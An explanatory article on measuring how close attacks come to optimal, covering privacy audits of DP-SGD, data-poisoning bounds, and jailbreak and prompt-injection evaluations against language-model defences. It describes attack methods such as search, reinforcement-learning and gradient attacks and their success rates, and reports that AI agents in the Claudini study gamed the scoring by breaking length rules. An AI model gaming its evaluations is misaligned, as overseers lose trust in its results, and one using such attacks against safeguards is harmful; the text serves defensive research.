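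This calculation treats the two rates as exact, but an auditor has to estimate them by training many models with and without the record. With 1,000 models of each kind, the attack would correctly report that the record was used in about 25 of the models trained with it, and wrongly report the same for about 10 of those trained without it. Standard 95% confidence intervals then allow a true positive rate as low as 1.6% and a false positive rate as high as 1.8%, so the data are compatible with a privacy parameter of zero. With 100,000 models of each kind, the lower bound on the privacy parameter rises to about 0.8.

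### Six attackers against one proof

Researchers call this kind of measurement privacy auditing. Most audits concern DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step, DP-SGD computes a gradient for every record in a small random batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, and adds random noise to the result.

The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step and can insert any gradient within the length limit. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) tested which of these powers matter by giving attackers progressively more of them.

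| Attacker | Sees | Controls | Measured privacy parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Outputs of the final model | Nothing | 0.31 of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Static poisoning | The final model | One crafted record | Higher than with API access |
| Intermediate models | The model after every step | One crafted record | 0.25 of 2 (shopping records) |
| Adaptive poisoning | The model after every step | A new crafted record at each step | 0.37 of 2 (shopping records) |
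| Gradient | The model after every step | An inserted gradient | Higher again |
| Malicious dataset | The model after every step | An inserted gradient and all the other data | 3.6 of 4 |

The last attacker fills the dataset with examples whose labels the untrained model already predicts, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the model never changes. Only the added noise then hides the inserted gradient. The proof covers this case, even though nobody would train a model this way.

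Some of the gap in the first row is sampling error. The attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which would imply a privacy parameter of about 2.1 if they were exact. Allowing for error over 1,000 trials reduced this to 0.31. Even an attack that was right in all 1,000 trials could not have shown a value above 5.60, so an audit of this size can't confirm a theoretical value of 10.

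### Two readings of a gap

When the measured value is far below the theoretical one, either the proof is too pessimistic or the attack is weak. Nasr and colleagues described both possibilities in 2021 and used the strongest attacker to decide between them. That attacker reached a measured value of 3.6 against a theoretical limit of 4, so the proof is nearly exact for the threat model it assumes, and nobody can tighten the limit much without assuming a weaker attacker.

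The remaining gap could come from a weak API attack or from real protection that the proof doesn't cover. An attacker with API access can do less than one who sees every step, so even the best API attack might fall far short of a limit proven for the stronger attacker.

Giving the attacker one new capability at a time helps show which restriction protects the data, if the attack uses each capability well. Seeing every intermediate model barely improved the attack when the crafted record stayed the same. When the attacker could also craft a new record at each step, the measured value on the shopping data rose from 0.25 to 0.37. The earlier attack had failed to exploit useful information in the intermediate models.

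In 2021, attackers who could insert gradients but had to use an ordinary dataset fell well short of the theoretical limit, which suggested that the other records gave some protection. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) corrected that impression in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They reported that the earlier result on CIFAR-10 was less than 1 when the limit was 8, while their own audit measured 7.09 with the same powers and an ordinary dataset.

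The attack inserts a gradient that is zero everywhere except at one parameter, where it has the largest allowed value. After each step, the attacker measures how far the noisy update points in that direction. After rescaling, these measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 without the inserted gradient and on 1 with it. The best way to tell two known distributions apart is to compare the probability of the observation under each. For two equally wide bell curves, this means checking whether the measurement exceeds a threshold, so the simple attack is optimal for this measurement. Each step gives a new observation, so two training runs are enough instead of thousands.

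### Choosing the right limit

The 2023 audit also improved the method for converting attack results into a privacy parameter. The general bound holds for every differentially private procedure, but a particular procedure may never reach it at most false positive rates. For example, with Gaussian noise, a privacy parameter of 1 and δ = 0.00001, the general bound allows a true positive rate of about 63% at a false positive rate of 23%, but the noise makes anything above roughly 31% impossible. An attack that achieves 31% is therefore optimal, yet the general bound converts its result into a privacy parameter of only 0.3 instead of 1. This gap comes from comparing the attack with the general bound instead of the limit for Gaussian noise, not from a weak attack or a loose proof.

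For Gaussian noise, the exact limit depends on one number μ, the distance between the two bell curves in units of their width. An auditor can estimate it from the attack's error rates:

$$\mu \;=\; \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{TPR}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The auditor replaces both error rates with their upper confidence limits and then converts μ into a privacy parameter. In one test with a worst-case dataset, this method gave a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, while the general bound needed 100 million. The table compares methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For full DP-SGD, the auditors computed the limit numerically, because random batches make it more complicated than a single pair of bell curves.

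| Theoretical value | General bound | Procedure's own limit | Procedure's own limit, Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The method requires the auditor to know what kind of noise the procedure adds. If the code adds a different kind, the conversion may be wrong.

Nasr and colleagues also repeated the 2023 audit with weaker attackers. Attackers who saw every training step but could insert only records, not gradients, still came close to theoretical limits below 10 on one network design, but not on another. Attackers who planted one record and saw only the final model measured about 1.6 against a theoretical limit of 8 on the better CIFAR-10 classifier. On a dataset of random pixels and labels, they measured nothing above zero.

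### Newer audits

The gap for attackers who see only the final model has since narrowed. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, report that audits now come within about 30% of the theoretical value in many threat models, including one where the attacker plants an image and sees only the final model. Some of these audits help the attacker in other ways. In one black-box audit, training starts from weights chosen to make the planted record easier to detect.

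Earlier audits of MST and AIM, two other private procedures that generate synthetic tables of data, measured zero privacy loss at a privacy parameter of 1. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) reports a nearly tight result at the same setting. The earlier zeros therefore didn't mean that the procedures gave extra privacy, at least in the newer audit's threat model.

Even a perfect attack would seem to fall short if the proven limit were not tight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) identifies the lack of tight theory for some ways of choosing batches, such as shuffling the data, as one of the main obstacles to tighter audits.

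Modi and colleagues found a gap in their experiments that nobody has explained. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly removes the records with the largest gradients in each class, up to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set in total. The filter scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering, and the original proof still holds. With a theoretical value of 10, the strongest planted record they tried on handwritten digits gave a measured value of 3.46 without the filter and 0 with it. A mislabelled digit gave 2.45 without the filter and 0.69 with it.

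Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered procedure is more private than the proof implies or auditors need stronger tests. Auditors plant unusual records because models memorise them, but the filter removes unusual records. A less conspicuous record might stay in the data and still leak, so the second possibility is worth taking seriously. The team designed some records to get past the filter and still measured less leakage than without it, but the proof doesn't settle whether a better-designed record would leak more, because it rules out only leakage values above 10.

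### Results above the limit

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that if an audit measures a value above the theoretical one, this is evidence that the procedure violates its claimed guarantee, for instance because the code doesn't do what the proof assumes. The 2023 audit tested this on deliberately faulty versions of DP-SGD, all with a claimed privacy parameter of 1.27. Like planted adversarial examples, deliberate bugs show whether a test can find a fault that is known to exist. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, the audit showed that the true value was above 35. When the code added too little noise, the audit detected the error at a true value of 1.57, while methods based on the general bound missed it even at 2.17.

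Sampling error can also push a measured value too high, especially if auditors choose their attack after seeing the results. A membership attack gives each model a score and answers "member" if the score is above some threshold. Many auditors try several thresholds and report the one with the highest lower bound. If 20 thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of giving a bound that was too high, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Real thresholds are applied to the same scores, so their errors are not independent and the true figure is lower, but the reported confidence level is still wrong.

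Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated published audits that chose thresholds on the same data they measured. Without a correction for this, the audits exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their confidence level allows. Valid methods gave lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller. An auditor can correct the problem by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and measuring on the rest, or by requiring more confidence for each threshold tried. The 2023 audit also chose thresholds on the data it measured, and its authors acknowledged that this makes the bounds technically invalid. Some attacks that seem to reach the limit may therefore be further from it than reported.

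### Privacy defences without a proof

Many privacy defences give up a formal guarantee for a more accurate model. Their designers can report only that the membership attacks they tried failed, so, as with image classifiers, a stronger attack might still succeed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five such defences on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier evaluations had understated leakage by about a factor of ten.

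One cause was averaging over all records. To show why this misleads, they describe a "name and shame" defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Averaged over a dataset of 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by only 0.002 percentage points, so the defence looks almost perfectly private even though it gives the named person no privacy.

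Real models also leak more about some records than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members overall but recognised the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. Differential privacy protects every record, so a fair comparison must use the worst case. Training thousands of models for each defence would take too much computation, so the researchers planted 500 records that imitate the most vulnerable ones and trained 64 models.

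They also adapted the attacks to the defences, starting from LiRA, which trains models with and without a record, fits a bell curve to each group's scores, and checks which curve better matches the model under attack. This approximates the optimal test, but it works badly if the score contains little information. The defence HAMP, for example, replaces the model's confidence values with random ones in the same order. Against HAMP, LiRA recognised only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that ignored confidence and checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted or flipped copies of the image did almost three times as well.

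SELENA, another of the five, came with a partial proof. It trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. The predictions for each record come only from models that weren't trained on it. SELENA's designers proved that these predictions reveal nothing about whether the record was in the data. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover predictions for other, similar records. When Aerni and colleagues planted mislabelled images, the attack recognised 13.8% of them. When they exploited the gap in the proof by also planting a near-identical copy of each image with probability one half, the attack recognised 52.7%.

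Finally, Aerni and colleagues compared the five defences with a version of DP-SGD that used so little noise that its privacy parameter was above 3,000. At that value the proven limit permits a perfect attack, so the proof gives no useful privacy guarantee. Even so, at similar accuracy (88% or slightly more), the best of the five defences leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD. This ranking again depends on the attacks used, and they don't claim that theirs are optimal. They used LiRA against DP-SGD because they knew of no better attack on the final model, so a stronger attack may yet show that DP-SGD leaks more than they measured.

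### Matched bounds in data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker adds false records to the training data to make the model worse. The strongest attack is the set of false records that causes the most errors, but there are far too many possible sets to search. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead computed an approximate upper limit on the damage and an attack that often comes close to it. The limit applies to defenders who remove outliers and then fit a model to the remaining data.

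A limit of this kind can come from reversing the order of moves. In reality the attacker picks the false records $P$ first, and the defender then fits the model θ that minimises the loss $L$. If the defender had to choose first, the attacker could respond to that choice and do at least as much damage:

$$\max_{P}\,\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta, P) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\,\max_{P}\, L(\theta, P).$$

The right-hand side is often easier to compute because, for a fixed model, the attacker only has to find the highest-loss records that the filter would accept.

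Steinhardt and colleagues found that two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, resist poisoning even with a simple filter. This finding comes from the calculated limit, not just from failed attacks. By contrast, adding 3% false records to a set of IMDB film reviews raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

The limit assumes that the dataset is large enough for errors on the training data to predict errors on new data, and that outliers among the genuine records do not affect the model much. If either assumption is false, an attack could do more damage than the calculated limit. The limit also depends on the filter, because a different filter accepts different false records.

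*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks that get past several common filters. The attacks place false records close together, so each has similar neighbours and doesn't look like an outlier. A filter that stops scattered false records may therefore fail against a coordinated group, and its designers can't rely on a limit calculated for a different filter.

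## Judging attacks on language-model defences without a proof

Differential privacy provably limits every membership inference attack, but nobody has a comparable general proof for attacks on language models. Researchers study two main threats to these models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, with tools for sending messages, changing files or moving money.

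Without a proof, the only certain limit on an attack's success rate is 100%. If an attack reaches a success rate $S$ and the best attack in the same threat model would reach $S^*$, then

$$S \;\le\; S^* \;\le\; 100\%, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gap} \;\le\; 100\% - S .$$

If an attack succeeds 96% of the time, and those successes are genuine, the best possible attack can beat it by at most 4 percentage points. If it succeeds 3% of the time, the best possible attack could beat it by anywhere from zero to 97 points, so it is harder to establish how close an attack is to optimal when it fails.

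### Why exact solutions are out of reach

An exact solver needs a precise description of every allowed input. For images, the perturbation budget provides one. Text has no comparable measure of distance, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewording can preserve it. Attackers can also write prompts of almost any length, in any language or style.

Researchers can limit the length of an attack, but the number of possible attacks is still enormous. GCG, which changes a prompt one token at a time, typically looks for a string of 20 tokens to add to a request. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such strings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard run as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all. An image attack can follow a gradient in small steps, but a text attack has to replace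 whole tokens, and a slight change in wording can change the model's reply unpredictably. Even the best 20-token string would not show how much an attacker could achieve with a whole paragraph.

Proofs about narrower sets of inputs have the same weakness. Erase-and-check, which has a proof, tests whether the model refuses each shorter string of tokens within a prompt. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that attackers can get around such defences by writing jailbreaks in fluent language.

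Success is also hard to define. An automatic grader usually decides whether a reply is harmful, and an attack can exploit the grader's errors. For prompt injection, a program can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, but Nasr and colleagues found cases where this check failed. They had people decide the disputed cases.

Papers also use the term "attack success rate" for different quantities, as Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, explain. Let $I_{d,n}$ be 1 if attempt $n$ on request $d$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, with $N$ attempts on each of $|D|$ requests. Some papers average over all attempts, while others count a request as broken if any attempt works:

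$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I_{d,n}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n} I_{d,n} .$$

If exactly one of ten attempts works on each request, the average success rate per attempt is 10%, but the share of requests broken within ten attempts is 100%. Some papers also count a request as broken if any of several versions of the attack works. Luo and Han measured how much the number of attempts matters by repeating 100 plain harmful requests with no attack.

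| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 4% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 9% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 9% | 9% |

On Vicuna, an older open model, 75 extra attempts raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. A new attack given 80 attempts could therefore appear far stronger than a baseline given five, even if its method were no better.

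### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them on the defended system, selects the most promising and updates how it proposes new ones.

They used four families of attack. The gradient-based attack was GCG, which they ran against only one defence because they consider gradient methods for text unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed a text, saw the reply and its score, and tried again for five rounds. Training over many sessions made successful proposals more likely. The search attack kept a pool of texts and had one language model write variations while another scored them from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no score would have reduced this to random search. The fourth was a competition for people, with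 more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table gives results for seven defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
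|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% | 49% |
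| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The reported attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was 2%, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt, and in every case against StruQ, another defence that relies on training. It also bypassed Data Sentinel, which checks whether a text distracts a second model from a secret task, in every trial.

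A reinforcement-learning attack on circuit breakers had a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests. In an earlier test by Geisler and colleagues, GCG had a 23% success rate on requests from the same collection, even with an improved objective that used graded replies. The set-ups may differ, but the comparison suggests that GCG was still far from optimal.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked and the search had a success rate of only 47% to 81%. Spotlighting seems to help on this model, since the search's success rate was 28 points lower with it than without it. But the search may have missed texts that would have worked. Nasr and colleagues believe that several runs per scenario would achieve a high success rate on this model too.

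### People against automated search

The competition had 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

People succeeded on every one of these scenarios, so the best possible success rate is 100% and the search attack's optimality gap is 31 points. This gap can rarely be measured exactly for language models. Like planted adversarial examples, the texts that people found prove that an attack could have succeeded where the search failed.

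Much of the crowd's advantage over the search came from having many independent attempts. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two, so the comparison doesn't show that a person is a better attacker than the search. The 31-point gap applies only to a single run of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help it significantly, because its results vary a lot between runs.

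If a scenario has a 20% prior probability of being safe, and an attack with a 69% chance of finding an existing weakness fails, the earlier Bayesian formula gives a new probability of only about 45% that the scenario is safe. This estimate is rough because the scenarios share models and defences, and a new defence may be harder to search.

The competition also shows why average success is a poor measure of security. On GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked, but that was enough to break the scenario. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions worked with PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% without any defence. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants differed in skill and in how much effort they put into each challenge, so these rates don't measure a defence's strength.

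Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that an evaluation can at most "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*"

### Extrapolating from the number of attempts

Some researchers try to predict how an attack would do with more attempts than they can afford. Best-of-N jailbreaking sends a model many random variations of a request until one works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fits the success rate after $N$ attempts with a power law:

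$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b} .$$

For example, if the success rate is 20% after 10 attempts and 50% after 100, the left side falls from 1.61 to 0.69, a factor of 2.3. Dividing by 2.3 again gives 0.30, so the formula predicts a success rate of 74% after 1,000 attempts. In the paper's experiments, curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 7,200 with errors of 6.3% for images and 2.5% for audio. However, the predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack's final success rate was highest.

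A power law can arise because some requests are much harder than others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive prompt-injection attack on coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt on every task had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred attempts would be 99%. The much lower result suggests that some tasks are far harder to attack than others.

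These three figures are consistent with different success rates after 1,000 attempts. A fitted power law comes within about two points of each figure and predicts a success rate of 84%. But suppose the attack can never succeed on 37% of the tasks and has a 7.5% chance per attempt on the rest. This model gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%, an even closer match, and predicts that the success rate will stay at 63%. An evaluator would need many more attempts on the tasks where the attack has not yet succeeded to tell which model is right.

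Real data raise the same problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) stopped at 100 attempts, when its curves were still rising and many requests had never been broken. The paper tried to extrapolate with a model in which each request has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\, \beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\, \beta)} ,$$

where $B$ is the beta function and α and β set the shape of the distribution. The model fitted badly, even after the researchers allowed some requests to have a success probability of exactly zero. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt, and a long tail of others broke only rarely.

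An attack that fails in all of 100 attempts may still succeed with more. The 95% upper limit on its success probability per attempt is 3.6%. For example, an attack with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Researchers also disagree about which formula to use. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success doesn't follow a clean power law. Earlier work reported a change to exponential behaviour at large $N$, but this paper attributes the change to the limited size of the test sets. In any small set of requests, only the hardest few eventually remain unbroken, and their individual success probabilities then determine the curve.

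Even a perfect extrapolation describes only the attack that produced the data. In Luo and Han's table, the success rate from repeating plain requests to Llama 2 levelled off at 9% between 36 and 80 attempts. But an attack that disguised the requests reached 100% on the same model with 36 attempts, so the plain requests had levelled off 91 percentage points below the optimum.

Optimised attacks can also level off too early. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, even though people had found successful texts in every scenario where it failed. Their reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel had uniformly low scores early in training, then improved rapidly once it found a few texts that partly worked. An evaluator who stopped before then would have called the defence robust.

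### AI agents that design attacks

A better search method may make progress where another gets stuck. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that look for better methods by rewriting the attack program. The attacks use the target model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes it produce a chosen output. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had the code and results of 33 earlier attacks. It repeatedly proposed a new version, ran it and studied the result. Every version had the same amount of computation per attack.

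The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The team optimised the attacks on one harmful request and tested them on 40 others. The loss is lower when the chosen output is more probable.

| Attack | Loss on the training request | Loss on the other requests | Success on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
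| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The three older attacks had by far the lowest loss in training but did worst on new requests. An evaluator who ranked the attacks by training loss alone would have wrongly rated these three the best.

For each run, the table lists the version, out of about 100, with the highest success rate on the test requests. Choosing it on the test data inflates its score, as it did in the privacy audits. With 40 requests, the standard error of a 75% success rate is about 7 points, so this selection could account for part of the 32-point lead over I-GCG, but probably not all of it. The best versions from the two runs used different combinations of methods, and both beat every older attack.

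For the second experiment, the agents developed attacks that tried to make three small models produce random strings of tokens. The team then used these attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best older attack. The 82% is a serious baseline because the team had run 100 trials of automatic tuning on each of 25 older methods. No attack can beat 100%, so the agents' result is optimal on these instructions. However, the attack only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful series of actions.

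Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing methods. The agent's best loss was 2.12 when it started with GCG alone and 0.12 when it had the whole library. The few new ideas mainly helped the search escape local optima. Two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea, but *Claudini* suggests that this idea may be a local optimum, so their agreement is only weak evidence that no better method exists.

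The agents also exploited the scoring. After about 95 versions in the first run against the safeguard model, Claude began to use longer strings than the rules allowed, try many random seeds and start each search from the previous best result. This lowered the training loss but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that the random target string would fit in the input, so it started the search with that string. This shortcut was within the rules, but the team excluded it because it didn't improve the search method.

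Claude's best attack was not optimal even on the task the agent developed it for. Its loss on new strings was 0.26, while the shortcut's was 0.04. But against Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut did worse than tuned older attacks, so a lower loss on the development task didn't guarantee a stronger attack on the defence.

*Claudini* argues that this kind of search should be the minimum test for every new defence. This is a reasonable way to reject defences, because a successful attack counts whether a person or a program designed it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness. The attacks need gradients, so they can't run directly on closed models or on systems with ordinary program code between the parts. The attacks also always try to force a fixed output, which a model can produce without giving a harmful reply. The test's difficulty also depends on the agent. The best attack from the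 agent GLM-5.1 did worse than the best tuned older attack on the development task.

The paper calls its results a "lower bound" on what research agents can do, since a better set-up might produce new ideas. The results are also a lower bound on how well the best attack could do against the same models. Neither bound limits how much better an attack could be. On the safeguard model, for instance, a perfect attack could succeed on another 20% of requests.

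### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do that analysis for defences of image classifiers. The model was given a defence's code and had to write a program that attacks the defence. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 that experts rewrote as exercises.

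Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences, succeeding on 11 of 51 (21%). The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result on the exercises, 18 of 24 (75%), but the paper gives its success rate on the real defences as both 13% and 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defences running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A one-step gradient attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. When gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the models never found the right fix.

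These figures describe models from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. The benchmark also counts a defence as broken once accuracy falls below half its normal value. An attack that lowers accuracy from 80% to 39% passes, even if a better one would lower it to zero. A model with a perfect score could therefore break every defence in the benchmark without its attacks being near-optimal.

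The attack on JBShield is an example of the analysis that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. JBShield computes two scores from a language model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and blocks a prompt only if both are high. Its reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar realised that an attacker needs to lower only one of the scores, so they designed new objectives for GCG's automatic search. Simple changes did not work consistently, but their third version, which combined the harmful-content score with a term that suppresses refusals, succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the best case.

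Derya and Sunar then proposed their own defence. The best of their adaptive attacks on it succeeded 7% of the time and used 13 times as much computation. They knew the defence in full, but JBShield had looked just as strong until someone other than its designers attacked it.

Some of this analysis can now be automated. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the part of the paper that explains how the defence works. Their search attack reached a 76% success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 without information about the defence. When they gave it the paper and the details of the code, it quickly found a strategy specific to MELON and reached 95%. The search changed its approach to suit the defence, as an adaptive attacker does, but people had built it, chosen its scoring and checked the results by hand.

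*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* distinguishes adaptive attacks, which people design for one defence, from "adapting" attacks, which adjust themselves using the target's replies. Its own attack is adapting and needs no gradients. The paper presents it as a step toward a standard test, because jailbreaks have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Such a standard is difficult to build because an attack's success rate can vary so much between models. In Luo and Han's tests, one attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 3 and 2% to Llama 2, while another succeeded on 30% and 97% respectively.

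Automation works best when someone has already defined the right goal and can measure progress towards it. The dispute is now mostly about who finds that goal for an unfamiliar defence. MELON shows that a language model can sometimes find it, but a single automated run is still unreliable, since people broke nine scenarios that the search did not.

### A defence outside the model

All twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked rely on a model's judgement at some point. Newer defences instead restrict what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, and repeated the whole study three times.

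| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messages) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack targeted the part of Progent that still depends on a language model. That model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works, so the attack presented the malicious action as harmless and already approved.

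On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. An optimal adaptive attacker can always use the standard attack, so this result alone proves that the adaptive attack was suboptimal. Choosing the better of the two for each application gives an average success rate of 4.8%, so the adaptive attack's 2.6% is at least 2.2 points below the best possible. The workspace results don't measure Progent's effectiveness, because the small model ignored the injections even without a defence.

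Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording needed to get the rule-writing model's approval also made the agent less likely to obey. They could check this by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent. If it rarely worked there, its failure against Progent would be weak evidence that the defence works. They could also count how often the rule-writing model approved the malicious action, to tell whether the attack failed to get past Progent or failed to make the agent obey.

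The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template. It used no optimisation or gradients and did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only permitted actions. A search with many restarts, or a competition like Nasr and colleagues', would be a much harder test, preferably on a more capable agent. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, so an independent test would be more convincing. Progent's designers reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% under several adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, but those attacks also targeted the rule-writing model.

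Defences of this kind also come closer to offering a proof. If the rules are fixed and no permitted series of actions achieves the attacker's goal, no injected text can achieve it. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan all the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. One such defence, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection succeeded within its threat model.

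The guarantee depends on how good the rules are, and in Progent a language model can change them. It also covers only the actions that the rules control. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two ways to leak information indirectly despite the defence, and it doesn't claim that CaMeL stops injected text from making the agent give its user a misleading summary.
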